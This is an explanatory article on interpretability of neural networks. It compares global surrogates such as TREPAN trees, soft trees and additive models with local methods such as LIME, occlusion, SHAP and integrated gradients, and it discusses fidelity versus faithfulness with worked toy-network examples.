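# Global Surrogate Models and Local Explanations of Deep Neural Networks: Faithfulness and Readability

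## What is there to explain in a trained network, and what would make an explanation faithful?

Global surrogate models and local explanations are two ways to explain what a trained neural network does. A global surrogate is a simpler model, such as a short list of rules, fitted to imitate the network over a whole range of inputs. A local explanation covers one prediction, or the network's outputs close to one input. The demand for such explanations is partly legal. In the United States, a lender that turns down a loan application has to tell the applicant the principal reasons (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). Researchers have proposed using explanation methods to write these notices when a machine-learning model makes the decision. The notice serves its purpose only if the stated reasons are the ones the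 model's output was actually based on.

### What a network is made of

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers, such as an applicant's income and debts or the brightness of each pixel in a photo, into output numbers. Simple units arranged in layers compute the output. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and a network with two or more of them is usually called deep.

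The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. Without a nonlinear function like this, any number of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and its weights would explain the network. Which ReLU units output 0 depends on the input, and a reader can learn very little from the list of weights in a large network.

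Training sets a network's weights, rather than a person choosing them by hand. It usually starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction reduces the error on a set of examples. It finds that direction using a gradient, which lists how fast a function's output changes when each number it depends on changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights. Some explanation methods hold the weights fixed and use the gradient of the network's output with respect to the inputs, which gives a rough idea of which inputs the output is sensitive to.

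Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can know every weight exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene on any part of a network, and still not understand how it solves its task. They borrow a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation. There is little left to learn about a neural network's implementation, which is matrix multiplication on computer chips, but researchers still don't know the algorithm.

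### Same outputs, different steps

A network's behaviour is the output it gives for each input. Its computation is the series of internal steps from input to output. Two very small networks, each with two inputs, x1 and x2, are enough to show that different computations can produce the same behaviour.

Network A computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Network B computes x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2).

| Input (x1, x2) | A: the sum x1 + x2 − 1 | A: output | B: the unit ReLU(x1 − x2) | B: output |
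|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Networks A and B both compute logical AND on the four binary inputs, with an output of 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three, so testing only those inputs cannot distinguish them. Network A adds its two inputs and outputs the amount by which the sum exceeds 1, or 0 if it doesn't. Network B starts with x1 and subtracts any excess of x1 over x2, which leaves the smaller of the two inputs.

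At (0.5, 0.5), network A outputs 0 and network B outputs 0.5. Neither is a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* lists both formulas among the standard ways of extending AND to degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and both agree with ordinary logic when the inputs are 0 or 1. The networks' gradients also differ. At (0.9, 0.8), raising either input raises A's output, but B's output responds only to x2.

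Even testing a network on every possible input does not always reveal its computation. Swapping the two inputs in B's formula gives x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1), which also returns the smaller input. This new network matches B on every input, but its ReLU unit is active at (0, 1) and gives 0 at (1, 0), the reverse of B. In larger networks, many different internal computations can produce the same outputs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that in a two-layer network without ReLUs, the weights and hidden activations can drift continuously while the output stays exactly the same.

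He, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *The price of knowing how a network computes* that networks with different internal structures can produce the same outputs. They built two small noisy networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs have the same probability distribution at a chosen delay. At that delay, no number of trials that set the input and read the output can distinguish them, but recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Similar differences arise in networks that were not designed to show them. Among ten training runs of one language model, which differed only in their random starting point, one run carried the answer to a task in a single attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) and another carried it in five. Their accuracy on the task was 99% and 97%.

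### Two questions that sort the methods

Most explanation methods can be classified by whether they explain all inputs or just one, and by whether they fit a simpler model or score the inputs directly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches*, a survey by Islam, Eberle and colleagues (2021), uses similar terms. A global method explains a model's behaviour on an entire data set, a local method explains a particular prediction, and a surrogate is a simple model that emulates the predictions of an opaque one.

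A decision tree fitted to a network's outputs is a simpler model that covers all inputs. LIME, a widely used local method, also fits a simple model, but only on a neighbourhood, a set of altered versions of the input being explained. Shapley values, which come from game theory, give each feature a score for its part in one prediction. Local explanations that give such scores are called attributions, and they often need a baseline, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". Scores can also be global. A partial dependence plot, for instance, shows the average effect of one feature on the output across a data set. The border between global and local is not always sharp. Islam and colleagues, who worked with mortgage default data, note that one can draw a separate curve for each borrower, and that the average of those curves is the partial dependence plot.

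A surrogate can imitate a network's internal parts as well as its outputs. In a replacement model, researchers copy the network but swap some internal parts for more readable ones trained to imitate the originals. A common score for the imitation is the fraction of variance explained, the share of the variation in a set of values that the reconstruction recovers. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. All of these methods depend on the inputs used for fitting or training. Inputs unlike those are out of distribution, and a surrogate may imitate the network poorly on them even if it scores well elsewhere.

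### Five properties of an explanation

Fidelity is how often, or how closely, an explanation's predictions match the network's outputs on a stated set of inputs. If the formula of network A is used as a surrogate for network B, its fidelity is 100% on the four binary inputs but drops to 80% when the test also includes (0.5, 0.5). A fidelity figure is therefore close to meaningless without the set of inputs.

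Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the computation that produced the output. A's formula is not very faithful to B, because it describes a sum that B never computes.

Readability is how easily a person can follow an explanation. Researchers often approximate it by length or number of parts, such as the depth of a decision tree. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an explanation should be simple enough for a researcher to notice when it behaves unexpectedly. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone reruns the method or alters the input slightly.

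The literature uses these words inconsistently, especially "fidelity" and "faithfulness". *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) uses both to mean how well an explanation captures a model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation is one that helps an observer predict the model's output on related inputs. This standard is sensible, and anyone can test whether an explanation meets it. But it would make A's formula a faithful explanation of B for people who use only zeros and ones as inputs.

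Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid the confusion by splitting the term. Behavioural faithfulness means that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, which is close to what fidelity measures. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate values in the explanation to be close to the activations in the corresponding layers of the network. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) adopt this definition in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* and stress that the match is relative to a particular range of data and may be approximate. An approximate match can look like the one between the toy networks, where the activations of A's ReLU unit and B's agree on two of the four binary inputs, although the outputs agree on all four.

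### Faithful or merely convincing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an influential opinion piece on language processing, defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the model reached it.

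They also describe an imaginary system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People would probably do better at their task with this system than without it, because the sensible-looking highlights come with the correct answers. But every highlight would still be false as a statement about the model. Better user performance is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. Approval from human judges is not evidence either, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

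How do researchers test for faithfulness, then? Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests in use:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Fidelity tests lean on this. Networks A and B violate it on binary inputs, and B and its mirror image violate it everywhere.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. This is the basis for treating stability as a sign of faithfulness.
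- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Tests that delete the supposedly important parts rely on it. AND is a simple counterexample, since x1 contributes nothing unless x2 is present.

The paper does not claim that these assumptions are true, and it says that any method is unlikely to satisfy them fully. An explanation approximates the model and loses information, so the two will always differ on some inputs. The paper therefore considers it unproductive to find such an input just to prove that yet another method is "not faithful". It calls strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and proposes judging how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or within a given region of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the distinction and the idea of degrees, and adds that a check of an explanation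 must be able to refute it.

Measures of how faithful an explanation is can disagree. Suppose the claim is that x1 was the important input at (1, 1), with 0 as the baseline. One common measure, comprehensiveness, is how much the output drops when x1 is removed. The output falls from 1 to 0, the best possible result. Another, sufficiency, is how little the output drops when only x1 is kept. The output again falls from 1 to 0, which is now the worst possible result. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures, and a third that compares predicted with actual changes in the output, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They hold that the general requirement of faithfulness, though not empty, leaves choices open, such as which comparisons count, and that whoever runs the test has to justify those choices for the use at hand.

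Faithfulness is harder to test than fidelity or readability. Anyone with access to a network can measure a surrogate's fidelity by running both on the same inputs, and people can judge an explanation's readability by reading it. Faithfulness is the property that matters when someone relies on an explanation as a reason, but researchers can test it only indirectly. They can read every activation, but in a large network no activation is labeled with the algorithm and step it belongs to. Tests therefore use proxies, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, observes that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Some may not measure the computation. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that the tests then in use for explanations in words used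 only a model's outputs, and so measured whether the model was consistent with itself.

Looking inside a network helps, but it doesn't settle which explanation is faithful. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to check every candidate part. Many different parts each reproduced the network's full behaviour without error, and two incompatible algorithms both scored perfectly on a test that alters internal values and compares the effects. Narrower claims seem to fare better. An audit by He and colleagues used interventions to certify, at a stated error rate, 220 of 223 claims about which components carry a given task in language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters. Such a claim might be that two attention heads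 are enough to carry the answer, but this would not explain how the model finds it.

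## How is a global surrogate built, and how closely does it follow the network?

To build a global surrogate, researchers choose a set of inputs, run the network on each one and record its outputs, fit a readable model to those input-output pairs, and measure fidelity on inputs they held back from the fitting. The network's outputs take the place of the correct answers, so if the network wrongly rejects a loan applicant, a good surrogate should reject that applicant too.

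The fitting step has two goals that pull against each other. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) gives the objective as a sum:

minimise over g: (fidelity loss of g on a set of inputs) + λ × (complexity of g)

Here g is the surrogate. The fidelity loss measures how far its predictions are from the network's outputs, and the complexity might be the depth of a tree or the number of rules. The researcher picks λ. When λ is 0, only fidelity counts, so the surrogate can grow without penalty. Raising λ gives smaller surrogates that match the network less closely. Some methods set a hard size limit instead of a penalty.

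A stricter approach requires the surrogate to match the original model on every possible input, not only on the chosen ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes how Vidal and Schiffer achieved this in 2020 by turning an ensemble of decision trees into the smallest single tree with identical outputs. But even checking whether a tree is equivalent to an ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. For deep networks, researchers usually settle for measuring how closely the surrogate matches the network on a finite sample.

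### One surrogate, several fidelity figures

Network A, which computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), is small enough that its surrogate can be built by hand. The inputs are the four pairs of binary values, and the readable model is a weighted sum of x1 and x2 plus a constant. Least squares gives −0.25 + 0.5x1 + 0.5x2.

| Input (x1, x2) | Network A | Linear surrogate | Surrogate above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
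| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.25 | no |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.25 | no |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | no |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.75 | yes |

If the surrogate's values above 0.5 count as 1 and the rest as 0, it matches the network on all four inputs, so its fidelity is 100%. The other common measure is R², the fraction of variance explained. Every prediction is off by 0.25, so the mean squared error is 0.0625. The variance of the network's outputs is 0.1875, so R² is 1 − 0.0625/0.1875, or 2/3. R² also depends on the choice of inputs. On inputs spread evenly over all values between 0 and 1, the same formula has an R² of 0.625.

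Real data show the same dependence. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measured the R² of the best linear surrogate for several small networks. R² was 0.92 for a network that predicts medical insurance costs and about 0 for one trained on a wavy curve. For a network trained on California house prices in the middle 80% of the income range, R² was about 0.65 within that range but 0.29 for the poorest tenth.

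Fidelity is also different from accuracy. Eshbaugh's insurance surrogate predicted the actual costs with an R² of 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the costs. Someone who wanted to learn about insurance costs would have done better to fit the linear model than to train a network and build a surrogate for it.

### TREPAN: growing a tree by querying the network

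A decision tree can reproduce AND exactly, which no linear formula can do. The tree is a flowchart in which each internal node holds a test on the input and each leaf, at the end of a path, holds an answer. A tree that tests whether x1 is above 0.5 and then whether x2 is above 0.5 reproduces network A on the four binary inputs.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that extracts decision trees from trained networks. TREPAN only needs to be able to run the network, while many earlier methods needed a special kind of network or training procedure.

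It starts by replacing the correct answers in the training data with the network's outputs. The tree begins as a single leaf and grows one node at a time. At each step TREPAN expands the leaf n with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity(n) is the estimated share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. Suppose 40% of inputs reach one leaf, with 90% agreement, and 10% reach another, with 50% agreement. Their scores are 0.04 and 0.05, so TREPAN expands the less visited leaf first, because more of the disagreements are there.

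A tree learner chooses the test at a leaf using the examples that reach it. Every split divides the data, so in ordinary tree learning the tests near the bottom are based on only a few examples. TREPAN adds to them by generating new inputs and running the network on each one. It draws a value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path to the leaf. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 inputs, real and generated combined, before each split. Because it draws each feature separately, it can produce combinations that never occur in practice, such as a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment.

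The tests are m-of-n expressions, which are true when at least m of n listed conditions hold. For example, AND is 2-of-{x1 = 1, x2 = 1}. TREPAN starts with the single condition that best separates the network's classes. It then tries adding another condition, either leaving m unchanged or raising it by one, and keeps changes that improve the separation. These tests make the tree much smaller, but each node takes longer to read. A tree with one condition per node needs 19 internal nodes to express "at least three of these five symptoms", while TREPAN needs one.

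TREPAN does not split a leaf if, with 95% confidence, the network gives the same answer for at least 95% of the inputs that reach it. It also stops growing the tree at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes. They tested the method on four tasks and compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data.

| Task | Fidelity of TREPAN tree | Average internal nodes | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: TREPAN tree | Accuracy: C4.5 tree |
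|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 9.2 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 10.0 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 11.2 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

These are good results for trees of about ten nodes. But on the promoter task, which is to recognise where in DNA the copying of a gene begins, the tree agreed with the correct answer more often (87.6%) than with the network (85.7%), even though TREPAN fitted it to the network. Because the task has only two possible answers, these figures imply that the tree repeated only about 40% of the network's mistakes. A surrogate of an accurate network can get a high fidelity score largely by answering correctly, but a person checking the network probably cares most about the cases where the network is wrong.

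The networks were also small, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, later applied TREPAN to ensembles of networks, exchange-rate prediction and elevator control. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2021), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, argue that the 1990s claims of close approximation were based on very small problems, where a tree trained directly on the data was nearly as accurate as the network. This description fits three of the four tasks fairly well, but not heart disease, where the C4.5 tree was 13.5 percentage points less accurate than the network.

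### Does the same network give the same tree twice?

A method that draws random inputs can return a different tree each time it runs. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, reduced this problem by sampling more carefully. Their algorithm fits a mixture of Gaussians (bell-shaped clusters) to the training inputs, so the inputs it samples keep some of the correlations between features. To split a leaf, it samples new inputs that satisfy the conditions on the path to that leaf, labels them by running the model, and picks the threshold on a single feature that best separates the classes.

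An older method, born-again trees, samples inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the leaf. If one input in 1,000 reaches it, 20,000 draws leave about 20 usable examples, whereas active sampling would provide 20,000.

Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, their tree converges to the one that the same greedy procedure would build with unlimited samples. The guarantee covers only sampling noise, so a tree whose size limit is too small can converge and still match the model poorly.

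To test stability, they extracted ten trees from one model and compared every pair, measuring the share of corresponding nodes that had the same feature and threshold. The average share was 0.52 with 2,000 samples and 0.67 with 20,000, compared with 0.22 and 0.25 for born-again trees. Even with 20,000 samples, about a third of the nodes differed between two runs, so a reader shouldn't put much weight on any one node. The test used a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) that predicts diabetes risk, and the figures may not hold for neural networks.

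The same paper reports fidelity for a few neural networks using the F1 score, which combines the rates of false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. The extracted trees scored 0.956 on breast cancer data, 0.997 on skin disease data and 0.842 on prostate cancer data. Trees built with CART, a standard algorithm, scored 0.949, 0.964 and 0.820. Each data set had fewer than 600 examples.

Trees like these can be useful even when imperfect. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), Bastani and colleagues trained ten neural networks to identify the origin of wines. Five of the networks performed well and five poorly. In the trees extracted from them, a test on chlorides near the top was almost perfectly correlated with poor performance, and no tree from a good network had one. This gave the researchers something specific to investigate, but it did not establish how the networks used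 chlorides, because a surrogate can match a network's outputs without computing them the same way.

### Soft trees and additive curves

A tree does not have to test one feature at a time. In the soft decision trees of Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, each internal node takes a weighted sum of all the inputs and turns it into a probability of branching right:

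p = σ(β(w · x + b))

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, w and b are the node's weights and bias, and a larger β makes the decision sharper. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. Because the tree's output varies smoothly with its parameters, gradient descent can train the whole tree at once. Frosst and Hinton trained their tree on a blend of the true labels and the network's predictions.

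On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the true labels alone and 96.76% when trained with the network's help. The network itself reached 99.21%. The paper gives no fidelity figure, but the error rates of the network and the tree trained with its help imply that the two agreed on between 96% and 97.5% of the test digits. Frosst and Hinton wanted a replacement for the network more than a description of it, and they say that the tree "works in a completely different way". The tree is also less readable than its shape suggests, because the explanation for one digit is a path of eight filters, each with a weight for every pixel.

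Additive surrogates use a sum of curves instead of a tree. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) approximate a network by a constant plus one curve per feature, h0 + h1(x1) + h2(x2) + …, and choose the curves that minimise the mean squared difference from the network's outputs. A reader can plot each curve and see, for instance, how predicted risk changes with age. Tan and colleagues tested the method on networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. On a loan-scoring task, its error was less than half that of a surrogate assembled from partial dependence plots, but on a credit data set the two errors were almost equal.

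They also tested the method on a case where the answer was known. They trained a network on medical data with blood oxygen and breathing rate sorted into bins, then fitted the curves using the unbinned values. The curves showed steps at the edges of the bins, so the method had recovered a real feature of the network's behaviour.

A sum of curves can't represent an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. With binary inputs, each curve has only two points, so a straight line fits as well as any curve. The best additive surrogate of network A is therefore also −0.25 + 0.5x1 + 0.5x2, and the third of the variance it misses is all due to interaction. Tan and colleagues can add terms for pairs or triples of features, but those are harder to plot and read.

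### Images and text

These surrogates are readable only if the features they use mean something to a person, as age and blood pressure do. The brightness of one pixel does not, and moving an object slightly to the left can change the result of every pixel test without changing what the picture shows. Hada and colleagues call trees that test one feature per node "wholly inadequate" for pixels. Words are slightly better features, but their meaning depends on the words around them.

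Trees can also become too large to read when the features are meaningful. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fitted trees to neural controllers that received 50 features. Each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. Trees of that size can still be used for automated checking, and one decision involves at most 15 or 20 tests. But even 1,800 tests are far too many for a reader to take in as a summary of the whole controller.

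One remedy is to describe the input with features that people understand. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, studied six networks that score school essays, all based on the language model DeBERTa. They computed 61 features of each essay, such as sentence length and vocabulary. Linear models that used a few combined scores reached R² values between 0.26 and 0.86, even on the essays used to fit them. A random forest using all 61 features reached 0.81 to 0.95 on held-out essays. But this forest had 100 trees of up to ten levels, so Hemenway and Wolfe needed an attribution method to find out which features mattered in the surrogate.

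Another remedy is to take the features from inside the network. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared rules based on such features with rules based on literal words, using language models fine-tuned to classify text. On five tasks, the word-based rules matched 61.4% of the model's decisions with one word and 74.6% with 32. Always guessing the model's more common answer would have matched about 53%. The other rules used variables read from the model's intermediate activations and named after the vocabulary words those activations point towards. These rules matched 80.4% of the decisions with one variable and 91.6% with 16.

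The gap between word rules and internal rules depends on the task. With 16 features each, rules based on literal words did nearly as well on spam messages (92.3% against 98.3%) but much worse on sentiment (62.3% against 84.3%). Gao and colleagues also looked at 281 cases where the model's answer was wrong, so a surrogate couldn't match the model by being right. The internal rules agreed with the model in 66.2% of these cases and the word rules in 50.9%, so even the internal rules failed to reproduce about a third of the mistakes.

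The names of these variables can be misleading. On average, fewer than 10% of activations occurred where the named word was in the text. In the sentence "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", for example, the variable called "amazing" was active at the word "soooo", though the variables "bad" and "worse" outweighed it. Hada and colleagues' method has a similar limit with images. It fits trees to the internal features of image networks and imitates only the final layers, so it doesn't show how the network computed those features from pixels. Replacement models are meant to cover those earlier steps too.

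*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent fidelity for images. It explains a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. For one class at a time, the method learns a set of recurring image parts from the network's internal activations and gives each part a few points on a scorecard. On the beagle scorecard, the top of the head is worth 5 points and the ears are worth 2, and an image needs 6 points to count as a beagle. Across 20 randomly chosen classes, the scorecards reached 98.4% fidelity, with equal weight given to the group of images that the network puts in the class and the group that it doesn't. Nearly all the scorecards used only four to six parts.

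That figure is impressive, but most of the images outside the class were easy to tell apart from it. Tredowicz and colleagues also tested images from the five most similar classes, using only images the network had rejected. The scorecards rejected only 62% of these, and the beagle card only 16%. The surrogates also matched the network poorly on edited images. When covering a part with pixels from another picture changed the network's answer, it changed the answer of the more flexible model, from which the researchers derive the scorecards, in only 2% to 4% of cases. The scorecards' answers rarely changed in these cases either.

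Tredowicz and colleagues also had people use the scorecards to predict the network's yes-or-no answers for new photos. After studying a card and six solved examples, participants were right 60.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On photos where the card and the network disagreed, they were right only 30% of the time, because they followed the card.

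## What do local explanation methods compute?

A rejected loan applicant needs an explanation of one decision, and a summary of the lender's whole model may describe that decision badly. Local methods therefore describe the network only around a single input. Most of them return an attribution, which is a score for how much each feature contributed to the output. To compute one, researchers have to decide what counts as near the input and what it means for a feature to be absent. Few networks accept an input with a missing feature, so researchers have to replace it with some other value.

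### LIME: a linear model fitted around one input

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, builds a surrogate on a neighbourhood. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier, since it only needs to run the model. LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. A string of ones and zeros records which parts are present. The steps are then:

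1. Make many altered copies of the input by removing randomly chosen parts. LIME deletes absent words and turns absent patches grey.
2. Run the model on each copy and record its output for the class in question.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Select K parts with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, and fit a linear model to those parts. Its weights are the explanation.

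The model g that results is an approximate solution to

minimise over g: Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, z is an altered copy, z′ is its string of ones and zeros, and π(z) is its weight. The complexity penalty Ω(g) is infinite for a model that uses more than K parts. Distant copies still count in the sum, but only a little.

In one example, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier (not a neural network) that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

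The LIME paper acknowledges two limits of the method. Knowing which patches are present cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photos "retro", because the tone covers every patch. And if the model is strongly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, so the paper suggests measuring how well the explanation fits the model on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

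### Occlusion and Shapley values

Occlusion is simpler: remove one feature and see how much the output drops.

score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i set to its baseline value)

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across images and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered that probability and changed the network's top answer to "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest internal feature near the end of the network responded to text on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel, so high internal activity does not prove a large effect on the output.

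For occlusion, "local" means inputs that differ from the original in one feature or patch, and "absent" means set to grey or zero. The result depends on the patch size. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, covered the same image with squares of different sizes, and the main subject stood out only with the larger squares.

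Network A computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), so its output is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Setting either input to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each input a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, although the output differs from its baseline value by only 1.

Shapley values avoid this double counting. The method starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in output. It then averages each feature's credit over every possible order. In network A, switching x1 first leaves the output at 0, and switching x2 next raises it to 1, so x2 gets a credit of 1. In the other order, x1 gets the credit of 1. Each input therefore has a Shapley value of 1/2.

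The general formula for M features is

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i: [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, |S| is the number of features in S, and the fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The "local" region now includes every combination of present and absent features, including some very different from the original input.

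SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a widely used family of methods based on this idea. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties:

- The scores, plus a starting value, add up to the model's output.
- Features that are absent from the input get a score of 0.
- If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score does not fall.

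LIME's usual weighting does not guarantee these properties. The equal-weight linear surrogate of network A, for example, gives 0.75 at (1, 1), not 1.

The theorem does not define "absent", and the scores depend on the definition. In SHAP, an absent feature is unknown, and v(S) is the average output given the known features. Suppose all four combinations of x1 and x2 are equally common. Network A's average output is 1/4 when neither input is known, 1/2 when one is known to be 1, and 1 when both are. Each input's score is therefore 3/8. If x1 and x2 were always equal in the data, each score would be 1/4. On such data, even a network that returned x1 and ignored x2 would give the two inputs equal scores, because knowing x2 reveals x1.

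Exact Shapley values require up to 2^M combinations, so in practice researchers approximate them. Kernel SHAP fits a linear model as LIME does, but with the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

for a combination with k features present, where C(M, k) is the number of such combinations. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the linear model to be exact at the baseline and at the original input. For network A with baseline (0, 0), the two scores must therefore add up to 1. The other two inputs both have an output of 0, so the best fit is again 1/2 each.

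Averages conditional on known features are also hard to estimate. A common shortcut treats the features as independent and fills in absent values from other examples, which can produce unrealistic combinations, as in TREPAN.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

At (1, 1), network A's ReLU is active, so raising either input by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01, and the gradient with respect to the inputs is (1, 1). "Local" here means infinitely close to the input. The method doesn't treat any input as absent, so it needs no baseline.

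Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between a rate of change and a contribution with a model of two investments:

final capital = 1.05 × x1 + 10 × x2

The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds $1.05 to the final capital if it goes into the first investment and $10 if it goes into the second. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second $10,000. The method known as gradient × input computes these contributions by multiplying each input by its gradient. Both rankings are correct, but deciding where to invest next requires the gradient, while explaining where the money came from requires the contributions.

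In a non-linear network, the gradient can be zero for a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though the output would fall to 0 if x were 0.

Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies it by the distance that each feature moves:

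IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For network A, the points on the line are (α, α). When α is below 1/2, the two inputs add up to less than 1, so the ReLU outputs 0 and both gradients are 0. Above 1/2, both gradients are 1. The average gradient is therefore 1/2, and each input changes by 1, so each input's attribution is 1/2. Integrated gradients attributions always add up to the network's output for the input minus its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough.

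In this method, "local" refers to the line between the baseline and the input, and "absent" means set to the baseline value. A feature that already equals its baseline value doesn't change along the line, so its score is 0. For images, the baseline is often a black picture, and a black pixel then scores 0 even if the network relies on it being dark. Changing network A's baseline to (1, 0) would give x2 a score of 1 and x1 a score of 0.

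Such scores can still reveal faults in a network. In one that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein, several atoms received identical scores despite being bonded to different atoms. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to a flaw in the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms and bonds.

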